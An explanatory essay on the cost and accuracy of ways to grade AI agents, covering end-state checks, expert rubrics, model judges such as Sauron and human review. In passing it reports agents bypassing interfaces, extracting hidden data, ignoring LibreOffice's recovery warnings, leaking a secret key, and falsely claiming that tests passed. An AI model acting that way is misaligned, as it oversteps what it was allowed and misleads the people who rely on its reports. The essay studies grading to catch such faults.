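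### Websites and checks written by a model

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) also automated the building of the environment. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 used screenshots of a real website to build a working copy, with a database and a Python library for reading the data. The agent then browsed its copy, reported bugs and fixed them.

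Next, a model wrote about 50 tasks for each site and a validation program for each task. One task is to find the name and minimum monthly price of the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted from cheapest to most expensive. Its validation program runs the same search through the Python library. A successful search confirms that the data needed for the task exists and provides the expected answer, so no person has to solve the task or write the answer key.

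Building a site, including debugging and writing its tasks, took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, or about 7 cents per task. Of 136 sites, 39 failed. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each usable site cost about $5 and each task about 10 cents, still a small fraction of the cost of 4.9 hours of a student's time.

Four graduate students reviewed a small sample of the tasks and their validators. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the validators judged completion correctly. The most common fault was that resetting a site could fill its database with new random values, so the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues found that running the validation programs again could detect and correct this.

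Even imperfect checks can help select training examples. Chae and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on runs that passed the checks, and its success rate on WebArena-Lite, a separate set of web tasks, rose from 7.9% to 13.9%. But an error rate near one in four would make it hard to rank two agents of similar ability.

### State that the checker doesn't inspect

An end-state check covers only the state its author chose to inspect, and some of the generated checks for recreated websites don't inspect the database at all. In one task on the copy of Best Buy's site, the agent has to sign in, save two products and report how many it has saved. The listed criterion is an answer of "2", which an agent could take from the instructions without saving anything. In a task on the copy of GameStop's site, the agent has to give a product's name and price, but the listed check requires only the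 name.

Checks that do read the final state can have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route can pass. One OpenComputer task involves arranging a piano piece for four instruments, and one of its checks requires at least 52 notes. By itself, that check would accept 52 wrong notes. For a recipe collection, another check requires exactly five notes in total, so it also catches any extra ones the agent created.

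The hypothetical shop's checker compares the whole database, so it can catch changes that nobody predicted. But it would miss a rude email that the agent sent the customer through a separate system. Comparing everything on a desktop computer would be harder, because logs and temporary files change constantly even when the agent does nothing wrong.

For some tasks, OSWorld 2.0 adds checks for harmful side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab as requested, but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. A checker that tested only for the uploaded project or the finished audio could pass both runs. Each additional check raises c, and someone has to anticipate the harm before writing the check.

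The final state may also reveal little about how the agent reached it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that, across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. An end-state check can pass such a run if the right file is there at the end. A grader has to examine the trajectory as well to catch this behaviour.

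## The case for reusable rubrics marked by a model

Tests and end-state checks depend on a program that can check whether work is good. No program can reliably determine whether an agent has replicated a research paper, written a sound investment memo or given good medical advice. But experts can agree beforehand on much of what the work should contain and put it in a rubric.

A rubric falls between a test and a reviewer who judges each run from scratch. Experts decide once what counts as success, which can cost as much as writing a test or more, but a model still has to read every run.

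### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers presented at ICML, a leading conference, in 2024. Each paper has its own rubric, structured as a tree. The top node requires that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each contribution has a branch, which divides into smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves.

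1. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's original authors clarify vague points. It may browse the web but may not use the authors' own code, and it never sees the rubric.
2. The agent writes code for the experiments, along with a script that should run them all and produce the results.
3. The benchmark copies this submission to a fresh virtual machine with a graphics processor and runs the script. This separates results that the code really produces from any that the agent typed into a file.
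4. A model judge marks each leaf as pass or fail.
5. A program works up the tree, giving each node the weighted average of the nodes below it. The value at the top is the replication score.

The rubrics have three types of leaf. A "Code Development" leaf is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly. An "Execution" leaf is met if the script ran a particular experiment. A "Result Match" leaf is met if the output supports a finding in the paper, for example that removing one term from a forecasting method makes its predictions worse in every set-up.

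Result Match leaves alone could identify a complete replication, but most attempts would then score nothing, so the other two types give credit for partial progress. Code Development leaves alone would also be enough if a judge could tell whether code works by reading it, but Starace and colleagues consider that infeasible in practice.

The judge marks each leaf in a separate request. It receives the paper, the addendum, the requirement, some neighbouring requirements and the relevant files, which are outputs and logs for a Result Match leaf and source code and documentation for a Code Development leaf. If the submission is too long, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. The judge then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description and gives its mark. Unlike judges that gather their own evidence, it can't open other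 files or run commands.

### A small tree worked by hand

This invented rubric has only five leaves:

```
Paper replicated
|
|-- Method implemented (weight 2)
|     |-- Core algorithm correct      Code Development   weight 3   PASS
|     |-- Optional speed-up correct   Code Development   weight 1   FAIL
|
|-- Main experiment reproduced (weight 3)
      |-- Training code correct       Code Development   weight 1   PASS
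      |-- Script trains every model   Execution          weight 1   PASS
      |-- New method beats the old    Result Match       weight 2   FAIL
```

The method branch scores 3/4 = 0.75, and the experiment branch scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50. The replication score is

(2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.60

If the judge wrongly passed the Result Match leaf, the score would rise to 0.90, but wrongly passing the optional speed-up would raise it only to 0.70. The weights therefore determine how much each wrong mark changes the score, as well as how much each success adds.

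SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule would fail this run. It would also have made PaperBench useless for comparing the agents of early 2025, because no run on any paper scored above 68%. With partial credit, average scores in the main comparison ranged from 2.6% for o3-mini to 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the rubrics and the marking cost

The costs that Starace and colleagues report are all from 2025:

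| Item | Cost per paper |
|---|---|
| Writing a rubric and addendum | Many tens of hours of labour, spread over several weeks |
| Grading one submission by hand | Tens of expert hours |
| Grading one submission with o3-mini | About $66 |
| Grading only its code with o3-mini | About $10 |
| Running the agent (o1, 12 hours) | About $400 |

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of the project. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it, often over several rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The team also struggled to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, so a larger budget would not automatically have produced more of them.

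The 20 papers' rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, an average of about 416 each, though one has 69 and another 1,963. At $66 per submission, each mark costs about 16 cents. The judge reads about 50 million tokens per submission, or about 120,000 per mark, and much of this text is repeated because every request includes the full paper.

To estimate the break-even point, assume that experts cost $100 an hour and that a rubric takes 50 hours, so F is $5,000. Starace and colleagues use the same wage in one of their own comparisons, where they put human grading at 12 hours, or $1,200. Suppose a reviewer without a rubric would also need 12 hours:

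n* = 5,000 / (1,200 − 66) ≈ 4.4

The rubric would then pay for itself on the fifth run, or on the ninth if it took 100 hours to write. The team did 646 runs for its published results, or about 32 per paper. For 32 runs, the rubric and judge would cost about $7,100 and the human reviewer $38,400.

The estimate is most sensitive to the reviewer's time. The 12 hours are for marking every leaf, and an expert giving only an overall verdict might finish sooner. At two hours per submission, the break-even point would rise to 38 runs, but a two-hour verdict would contain much less information than 416 separate marks.

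### How accurate the judge was

The savings matter only if the model's marks resemble an expert's. To check this, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial replications of five papers. Some replications were written from scratch and others were adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand, and the team compared each model's marks with the human marks.

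It reports the comparison as an F1 score, which takes account of both false passes and false fails. Suppose the human grader passes 50 leaves and the model passes 40, of which 36 are among the human's 50. The model's precision is 36/40 = 0.90, meaning that 90% of its passes are right. Its recall is 36/50 = 0.72, meaning that it found 72% of the leaves it should have passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

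F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80

A perfect judge scores 1. On JudgeEval, marking leaves at random scored 0.49.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The cheapest judge was not much better than chance, and o1 cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini but scored just 0.01 higher. GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and did worse, so price was a poor guide to quality. A buyer could learn this only by first paying people to grade some submissions. Grading five submissions at $1,200 each would add $6,000 to the up-front cost, or $300 for each of the 20 papers.

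The o3-mini judge marked about one leaf in six wrongly (an accuracy of 0.83). It was best on Result Match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and weakest on Code Development leaves, with an F1 of 0.72. Comparing a table of results with a claim in a paper is evidently easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct.

PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, skips the re-run and grades only Code Development leaves. It needs no graphics processor and cuts the grading cost from $66 to about $10. But the judge is least reliable on those leaves, and the grading does not test whether the code works. In the invented tree, the experiment branch would keep only its training-code leaf and score 1.0, raising the total from 0.60 to 0.90.

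The real scores differ in the same way. The agent built on o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, where it passed hardly any Execution leaves and no Result Match leaves. Across o1's results, the two scores have a correlation of 0.48, so code-only scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication. A team that wants to know whether agents can replicate research still has to pay for the full version.

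### Criteria for one task and criteria for many

Each PaperBench rubric applies to only one paper, but some criteria apply to many tasks, which spreads the cost of writing and checking them. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which a model grades a chatbot's reply, uses both task-specific and shared criteria.

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most apply to a single conversation. Another 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations, including one about referring users to emergency care.

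Physicians have checked the shared criteria far more thoroughly than anyone could afford to check the other criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 60,896 physician grades for the 34 shared criteria, or nearly 1,800 each. HealthBench users can test a new judge against these grades without hiring a doctor.

That study reused rubrics written for chatbot replies to mark 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The rubrics contained 35,028 criteria for individual conversations. The shared criteria appeared 6,152 times, or about 180 times each, and made up only 15% of the marking. They reduce the cost of a rubric but can't replace the criteria experts write for each task.

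Reusable criteria also seem to separate models less well. OpenAI's published scores for seven of its models ranged from about 83% to 93% on the consensus criteria, and from 32% to 60% on the whole benchmark. This is probably because a criterion has to be fairly general to suit many conversations. Most models already meet general standards of good conduct, and the details that distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one depend on the case.

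Task-specific criteria have their own weakness because different people write them. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one point above another, so scores for different conversations may reflect different personal standards. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which ties each one to published evidence. This suits medicine, where professional bodies have already paid for the guidelines, but investment memos and new research results have no equivalent.

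In a weighted average, many minor passes can also make up for a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* deals with this by using exactly 30 criteria per case and giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. Rubric writers therefore have to choose a scoring rule as well as criteria, and two reasonable rules can rank the same answers differently.

### Ten to twenty expert hours per task

PaperBench's rubrics are unusually large. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) use rubrics of a more ordinary size in *ProfBench*. They hired 38 professionals to write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, of the kind someone might give a junior colleague. One task asks for an investment memo on a body that sells bonds to fund vaccination. One criterion is that the memo should say that breaching the body's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating.

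For each task, one expert wrote the request and 15 to 60 criteria, then marked three models' answers against them. This work took 10 to 20 hours, or $1,000 to $2,000 at the assumed wage. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which suggests that even specialists often need help to write usable criteria.

Experts apply the resulting criteria consistently. When two more specialists marked 1,127 of the same items, their agreement reached 0.912 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the idea that experts can settle the standard in advance, since even those who may disagree about what makes a good memo rarely disagree about whether a memo meets the listed criteria.

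Model judges agreed less with the experts. Wang and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and the best reached 79.2%. They then subtracted a penalty for favouritism, since models tend to overrate answers from their own family. They measured how generously each judge marked three models' answers compared with the human marks, and the penalty was the gap between its most and least generous treatment. The gap was 13.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and under one point for the best judges. This bias matters most when a benchmark compares rival companies' agents.

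A judge that errs on many criteria can still give useful totals. The chosen judge's overall scores for the three models came within about 1.3 percentage points of the scores from human marks, because many of its errors cancelled out. This supports using the judge to rank models over dozens of tasks, but gives much less reason to trust its score for a single run, where there are fewer marks and errors have less chance to cancel.

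### Prices and accuracy since PaperBench

Marking about half of ProfBench's items cost $0.70 with gpt-oss-120b, a small open model, and $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two were equally accurate after the bias penalty. Wang and colleagues compare the $0.70 with the $1,320 cost of grading all 20 PaperBench papers. That comparison is misleading because their judge reads about 1,700 tokens per mark and PaperBench's reads 120,000, which accounts for a roughly seventyfold difference in cost before any saving from a cheaper model.

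*ResearcherBench* (2025), which grades written answers to research questions, shows the same effect using the same judge model as PaperBench, o3-mini. Each evaluation cost $0.13, about one five-hundredth of PaperBench's $66. The judge had an F1 of 0.80, but the validation covered only ten answers.

Judging has become cheaper since then, at least for short texts. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch gave several judges the same 5,003 items from essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and dialogues (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $20, or 0.4 cents per mark, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than $2. Two "decision models", which return only probabilities for the permitted answers, were cheaper still. Jev marked all the items for 6.3 cents, and Perplexity's Decider cost slightly less.

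PaperBench's 50 million tokens would cost $2.10 at Jev's price of 4.2 cents per million. But being able to mark a short essay doesn't mean Jev can find an error in ten files of code.

Accuracy has improved less than price. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, the three language models agreed with the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of items, and Jev agreed on 77%. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors too.

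On the criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters, which limits what a buyer gains by adding a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. If so, a buyer would do better to spend the money up front on finding those conventions and writing them down than on more judges.

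The choice of judge can also change a benchmark's conclusions. *Autorubric* (2026) regraded systems on ResearcherBench's 931 criteria with two judges. Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet as judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judges marked 435 proofs without marking schemes, for $2.74 in total. The best and worst of the three on an earlier set of proofs swapped places on this one, so a judge validated on one kind of work needs checking again on the next.

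Work by agents is harder to mark than essays or proofs, because the evidence may be scattered over a long record. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges such as GPT-5.4 by giving them a coding agent's trajectory and one criterion at a time. It found that overall scores differed much less between repeated markings by the same judge than between judges. This consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

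### Whether better judges allow coarser rubrics

Much of the expense of a detailed rubric comes from breaking a large judgement into pieces small enough for a model to handle. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will need less of this. Where today's rubric has dozens of leaves, an expert might then write "the main experiment is reproduced" and leave the judge to work out what that involves. F would fall because the expert would have less to write, and v would fall because the judge would have fewer marks to give.

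They tested part of this idea by merging the lower levels of a rubric. Below a chosen depth, the judge gave each branch a single score between 0 and 1 instead of marking every leaf. For one submission, cutting the tree at the third level reduced the grading cost tenfold and barely changed the overall score. They describe the result as preliminary and say the method worked badly in other cases.

The experiment shows a saving only in v, because the merged branches still contained the text of every leaf, which experts had already spent weeks writing. A tenfold reduction in v would save about $59 per submission, or about $1,900 over 32 runs. Under the earlier assumptions, writing a rubric half as long could save $2,500 before the first run. But the judge would then have to supply the missing detail, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

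A stronger model may not be enough. Some details in a rubric record choices that no judge could deduce from the paper. The original authors decided which results mattered most and what a fair replication could leave out, and Starace and colleagues say that other versions of their rubrics would have been equally valid. Other details only spell out what a competent reader would check anyway. In the rubric with 1,963 leaves, 1,815 are Execution leaves, and a good judge might cover many of those with one instruction to confirm that the script ran every listed experiment.

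Models could also help write the detailed criteria in a rubric. In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at summarising papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and that a machine-written rubric of this size was hard for people to review. Agents have since written usable rubrics for small code patches, which need about nine criteria instead of 416.

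A direct test would have experts independently write a short rubric and a long one for the same paper. Judges of different strengths could then mark the same submissions with both rubrics, and the team could compare their scores with an expert's. If the strongest judge did as well with the short rubric as with the long one, the extra weeks of writing would be unnecessary for that kind of paper.

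## The case for judging each run as it comes

Tests, end-state checks and rubrics require somebody to describe good work before an agent attempts the task. A developer can skip that step and have a person or model judge each run as it arrives. Grading can then start as soon as the task exists, and F falls to little more than the cost of writing instructions for the judge.

### Tasks with little reuse

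A checker is hardest to justify when a developer needs many different tasks and will use each only a few times. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Fara-7B*, where they trained a small Microsoft model to operate a web browser. In their pipeline, models invent tasks on real websites, agents attempt them, and model judges decide which attempts are good enough to train on. The resulting set has 145,603 trajectories across 70,117 web domains. Even if ten trajectories shared each task, writing checkers at OSWorld's rate of two hours each would take about 29,000 hours. A checker also couldn't read the private database behind a live shop or booking site.

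Three model judges grade each run instead. The first reads the text record and decides whether the actions and final answer fit the request. The second writes its own rubric for the task and passes the run if it earns at least 80% of the points. The third picks the most informative screenshots and compares them with the agent's answer, which can expose invented details such as a made-up calorie count for a smoothie recipe.

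Together the judges cost 2 to 5 cents per run, depending on the model, while producing the run cost between 57 cents and $1.03. These estimates come from a sample of 600 runs that averaged 19 steps, but runs in the full set averaged 6.9 steps, so the typical cost was probably lower. At 5 cents each, grading all 145,603 runs would cost about $7,300, plus the cost of grading those the judges rejected.

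The judges agreed with people on 83.3% of verdicts. They passed 16.7% of the runs people considered failures and rejected 18.4% of those they considered successes. Using cheap judging to select training data is riskiest on hard tasks, because agents succeed less often. If those error rates apply throughout and half the graded runs are real successes, about 17% of the accepted runs are failures. If only one run in five is a success, the figure rises to 45%.

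The invented tasks also still had to be screened beforehand. Awadallah and colleagues found that, without screening, up to 29% of them were impossible to complete or check, such as a request to make a phone call.

### Good solutions that a checker rejects

If a user asks an agent to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone in the classified ads, a checker may reject a valid listing that its author didn't foresee, while a judge can look at the listing and accept it.

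In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent trajectories from five benchmarks. The paper compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rule-based checks and 12 model judges. The rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, while the most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, passed 83.1%. However, 69.8% of the runs that the judge passed were real successes, compared with 83.8% for the rule-based checks.

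For every 100 real successes, these rates give the following results:

| Grader | Successes passed | Successes rejected | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 56 | 44 | 11 |
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 17 | 36 |

The judge correctly passes 27 more successful runs but wrongly passes 25 more failed ones. Under the formula for wrong verdicts, which uses the losses Lp and Lq, the judge causes less total loss only if the loss from a false fail is at least 92% of the loss from a false pass. That condition may not hold in training, where a false pass rewards bad work.

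Judges have improved since then. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested a newer judge, UV, on two sets of human-labelled runs. UV's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 and 0.58, compared with 0.44 and 0.26 for an older judge, WebJudge. On the second set, UV's false positive rate was 8%. The test used different runs from Lù and colleagues', so it doesn't directly replicate their result, but it suggests that the high number of false passes they found was partly due to the weakness of early 2025 judges.

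### What the trajectory adds

A run can end in the right state and still contain a mistake that matters to the customer. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes a shopping agent that recommended "slightly crunchy" liquorice twists when the catalogue called them chewy. The simulated customer chose another product, and the final cart was correct. An end-state check would pass this run, but a judge who compared the conversation with the catalogue found the false description.

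*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) grades a coding agent's whole session. Its 16 scenarios come from interviews with programmers about recent work and from anonymised summaries of real use. An agent attempts each scenario with a relaxed simulated user and again with an irritable one. Model judges score the end result, instruction-following, avoidable mistakes, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with. For each score, they write a review that cites evidence from the trajectory.

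Podivilov and colleagues also use formal checks wherever they can, such as running tests or confirming that the agent left certain files alone. They want both formal checks and trajectory review because a formal check gives objective evidence about a specific requirement but usually can't detect skipped validation, unsafe tool use or a misleading report. Reviewing the trajectory also makes reward hacking harder to hide, since a shortcut that satisfies the test still appears in the record. In 7 of 32 reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the judges found unreliable validation or reporting, including claims that tests had passed when the record showed failed checks.

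The overall score is a plain average of the five judge scores and the formal score, so an agent could fail every formal check and still get up to 83 out of 100. Teams that need working code may prefer to require agents to pass the formal checks, then use the judge scores to compare those that do.

A judge with access to the trajectory can still misinterpret it. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify unnecessary actions that might have side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were right.

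### How a judge works through a long run

A long run may contain far more text than a model can read reliably or cheaply, so current judges search for evidence instead of reading everything. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such judge, Sauron. In the paper's main example, a user asks a personal-assistant agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its run contains 51 recorded events.

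1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short guide to the run, which helps with the search but can't count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigating model queries the trajectory and the final state. Each query returns a limited amount of text. The model might first search for account lookups and then open the result of one.
3. The investigator submits factual claims, each with the location of its source. A program checks exact values. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage.
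4. The investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet" for each criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it. If the search budget runs out first, the criterion counts as unmet.

One criterion in the example requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent retrieved, so the criterion is unmet. Another criterion requires the agent to have consulted a Chase bank account before reporting the total. The investigator can reuse the account lookup it has already found and only has to check whether the lookup came before the report.

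Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other judges on 100 runs, using 2,586 criteria that people had marked. The F1 scores below measure how well each judge found unmet criteria. All five judges used GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per run is the total bill divided by 100.

| Judge | Evidence beyond the agent's final answer | F1 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | $2.98 |
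| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | $2.35 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | $0.76 |

Autorubric, which saw only the request and the agent's final answer, scored no higher than 0.70 with any of the eight models tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was too strict more often than too trusting, wrongly marking 557 criteria as unmet and 131 as met. This was probably because a brief final answer gave it no evidence of work the agent had done.

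Agent-as-a-Judge's score shows that more evidence is not enough by itself. In another test, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs, such as a tool call that reported success but changed nothing. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. When given the full trajectory, Gandalf detected 74% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 7%, and Autorubric detected 84% with a rate of 13%.

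Much of Sauron's price comes from the model behind it. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, it cost about 8 cents per run and scored 0.91, close to Gandalf's score with the expensive model. In a smaller experiment, turning off Sauron's claim checks cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03. Whether the checks are worth paying for depends on the losses from the extra wrong verdicts without them.

The table and the planted faults rely on runs by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a personal assistant. Sanayei and colleagues also tried Sauron on TRAIL, a set of 148 runs by other agents on research and software tasks. It located more of the known errors than Gandalf, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it cost nearly twice as much. None of these tests shows how well the judge would grade an agent that had learned to exploit it during training.

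### The criteria still come first

Sauron searches for evidence after the run, but people wrote its criteria beforehand, an average of 26 per run. Sanayei and colleagues don't report what this cost. Each ProfBench task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including marking three answers. If writing Sauron's criteria took even one hour at $100, it would cost more than thirty times as much as grading a single run. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for investigating each run, but weaker evidence for doing without a rubric.

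The wording of these criteria also caused most of the remaining errors. Sauron's verdict differed from the human one on 65 criteria, and in all but three cases the difference came from how the criterion was read. One criterion required a billing date of "May 22, 2026", and the agent had written "May 22". Sauron marked it as unmet, while the human annotators accepted it. Searching the evidence better wouldn't resolve these cases, because they depend on what the criterion's author meant.

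Fara-7B's rubric judge doesn't need a rubric prepared in advance, because it writes the criteria when it grades the run. The trajectory is part of its input at that point, so two attempts at the same task may be graded on different criteria. This matters little when a developer only wants to filter training examples, but it makes scores harder to compare between agents.

A judge may not always need separate criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that models graded open-ended written answers more accurately with a single rubric than with the task split into separate criteria. In several cases the single-rubric method matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. The judge had all the evidence in front of it in these tests, but in a long agent run, separate criteria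 also guide the judge's search for evidence.

### A bill for simulated customers and judging

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde published unusually detailed costs for testing their shopping agents. Each of eight agents completed 160 trials, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer and judging the conversations. The trials cost an average of $94 per agent, or 59 cents per trial, excluding the cost of running the shopping agent itself.

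The median costs listed for the judge's rubrics add up to about $60 per 160 trials, which suggests that judging cost roughly 37 cents per trial. The most expensive rubric, at $17.79, was for detecting false statements by the agent. A program checked claims about prices, stock and completed actions, and the judge handled only claims about product attributes, such as whether liquorice was crunchy. Giving the judge every claim would presumably have cost more.

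The scores are less certain than the cost, because nobody compared the judge with human markers. When GPT-5.4 regraded 300 trials, its scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.92 for the agents' tool calls but at only 0.49 for asking clarifying questions. The study also used a program to generate each customer's shopping list and the order of the requests in advance. New trials therefore needed little extra labour, but they still depended on a prepared environment.

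### How long people take

Reliable figures for human review are scarce. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) timed three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, checking errors flagged by a model judge. The reviewers took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-science coding run. At $100 an hour, that is about $33 and $50 per run. A full review would probably take longer, because these reviewers didn't have to search for errors that the judge had missed.

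Pisupati and colleagues also cite an estimate of about two hours to annotate a SWE-bench trajectory, or $200 at the same wage. An experienced engineer could do the task itself in about an hour. At the low end, *Memento No More* (2025) allows five minutes to read a failed run and identify the mistake, or about $8, but this assumes the reader already knows the kind of task.

Large studies therefore use models to draft annotations for people to check. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps. Annotating them by hand would take almost 3,600 hours at two hours per run. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently checked each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.78 to 0.94), but both had started from the same draft.

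The draft can influence reviewers. In the tests of UV, human annotators saw the judge's reasoning after giving their first verdicts. The judge's false negative rate on how well the agent had carried out the task then fell from 32% to 9%. The annotators may have noticed evidence they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Whether judges agree with people

Podivilov and colleagues say that their model judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. They base this on small, informal experiments and leave a proper study for later.

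*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a more formal test, in which two people and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the types of error in 42 trajectories from reasoning tasks. The model's labels matched the human labels with an average F1 of 0.61, while the two people's labels matched each other at 0.55. The model did as well as a second person, but that standard is low because the people often disagreed.

Graders often disagree when they have to explain a failure. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer science students agreed on which role was responsible for a failed run 66.1% of the time, and on the exact step where it went wrong only 40.3%. People agree more often on narrower questions. The two annotators in the Sauron study gave the same verdict on 95% of criteria, and those in *AgentRewardBench* agreed about success on 89.3% of the runs that two people reviewed.

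A model judge can also do badly when people agree almost perfectly. *PROBE* (2026) tested whether agents had broken four policies that required some interpretation. The human annotators disagreed on only one case. Across the other 207, they found violations in 20%. The model judge reported violations in 77%, and 121 of its 159 reports were wrong.

Using two judges can reveal doubtful verdicts, but it may leave people with a lot of runs to review. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet label 150 computer-use runs, the labels differed on 74 of them. The labels covered the cause of a failure as well as the verdict, so the models would probably disagree less on a simple pass or fail. But if a person spent 20 minutes on each of the 74 disputed runs at $100 an hour, the review would cost about $16 per run, averaged over all 150.

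## How many runs it takes to repay the up-front cost

Lawmakers also have to choose between settling a question beforehand and leaving it to be judged case by case. A legislature can set a speed limit, which legal scholars call a rule because the legislature fixes its content in advance. Or it can forbid unreasonable speed, which they call a standard because a court decides what was unreasonable after somebody has driven. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards.

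Whether a specific limit or a vague standard is cheaper depends on how often the law applies. Suppose a legislature spends $100,000 on studies to set a sensible limit, and each court case then costs $500 less. The savings cover the cost of the studies after 200 cases. For a situation that arises once a decade, the legislature would do better to write a vague standard and let a court work out the details if a case comes up.

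Kaplow wrote about law, and only part of his analysis applies to agents. Rules have a second advantage in law because people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what is required. A driver, for example, can look up the speed limit before setting off. An agent working on SWE-bench never sees the tests, so they can't guide its work, and the only remaining advantage is that each run takes less judgement to grade.

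Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set. Graders also differ in both ways. PaperBench's experts wrote hundreds of criteria per paper in advance, the check for SymPy's crash is a single line, and Fara-7B's judge writes its rubric only after the run. A check prepared in advance can cost little if it is short, and even less if a model writes it.

### Picking one patch out of sixteen

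*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI, measured the up-front and per-run costs of several graders on the same tasks. Scale AI sells evaluation data, so it has an interest in finding that prepared grading material is worth paying for.

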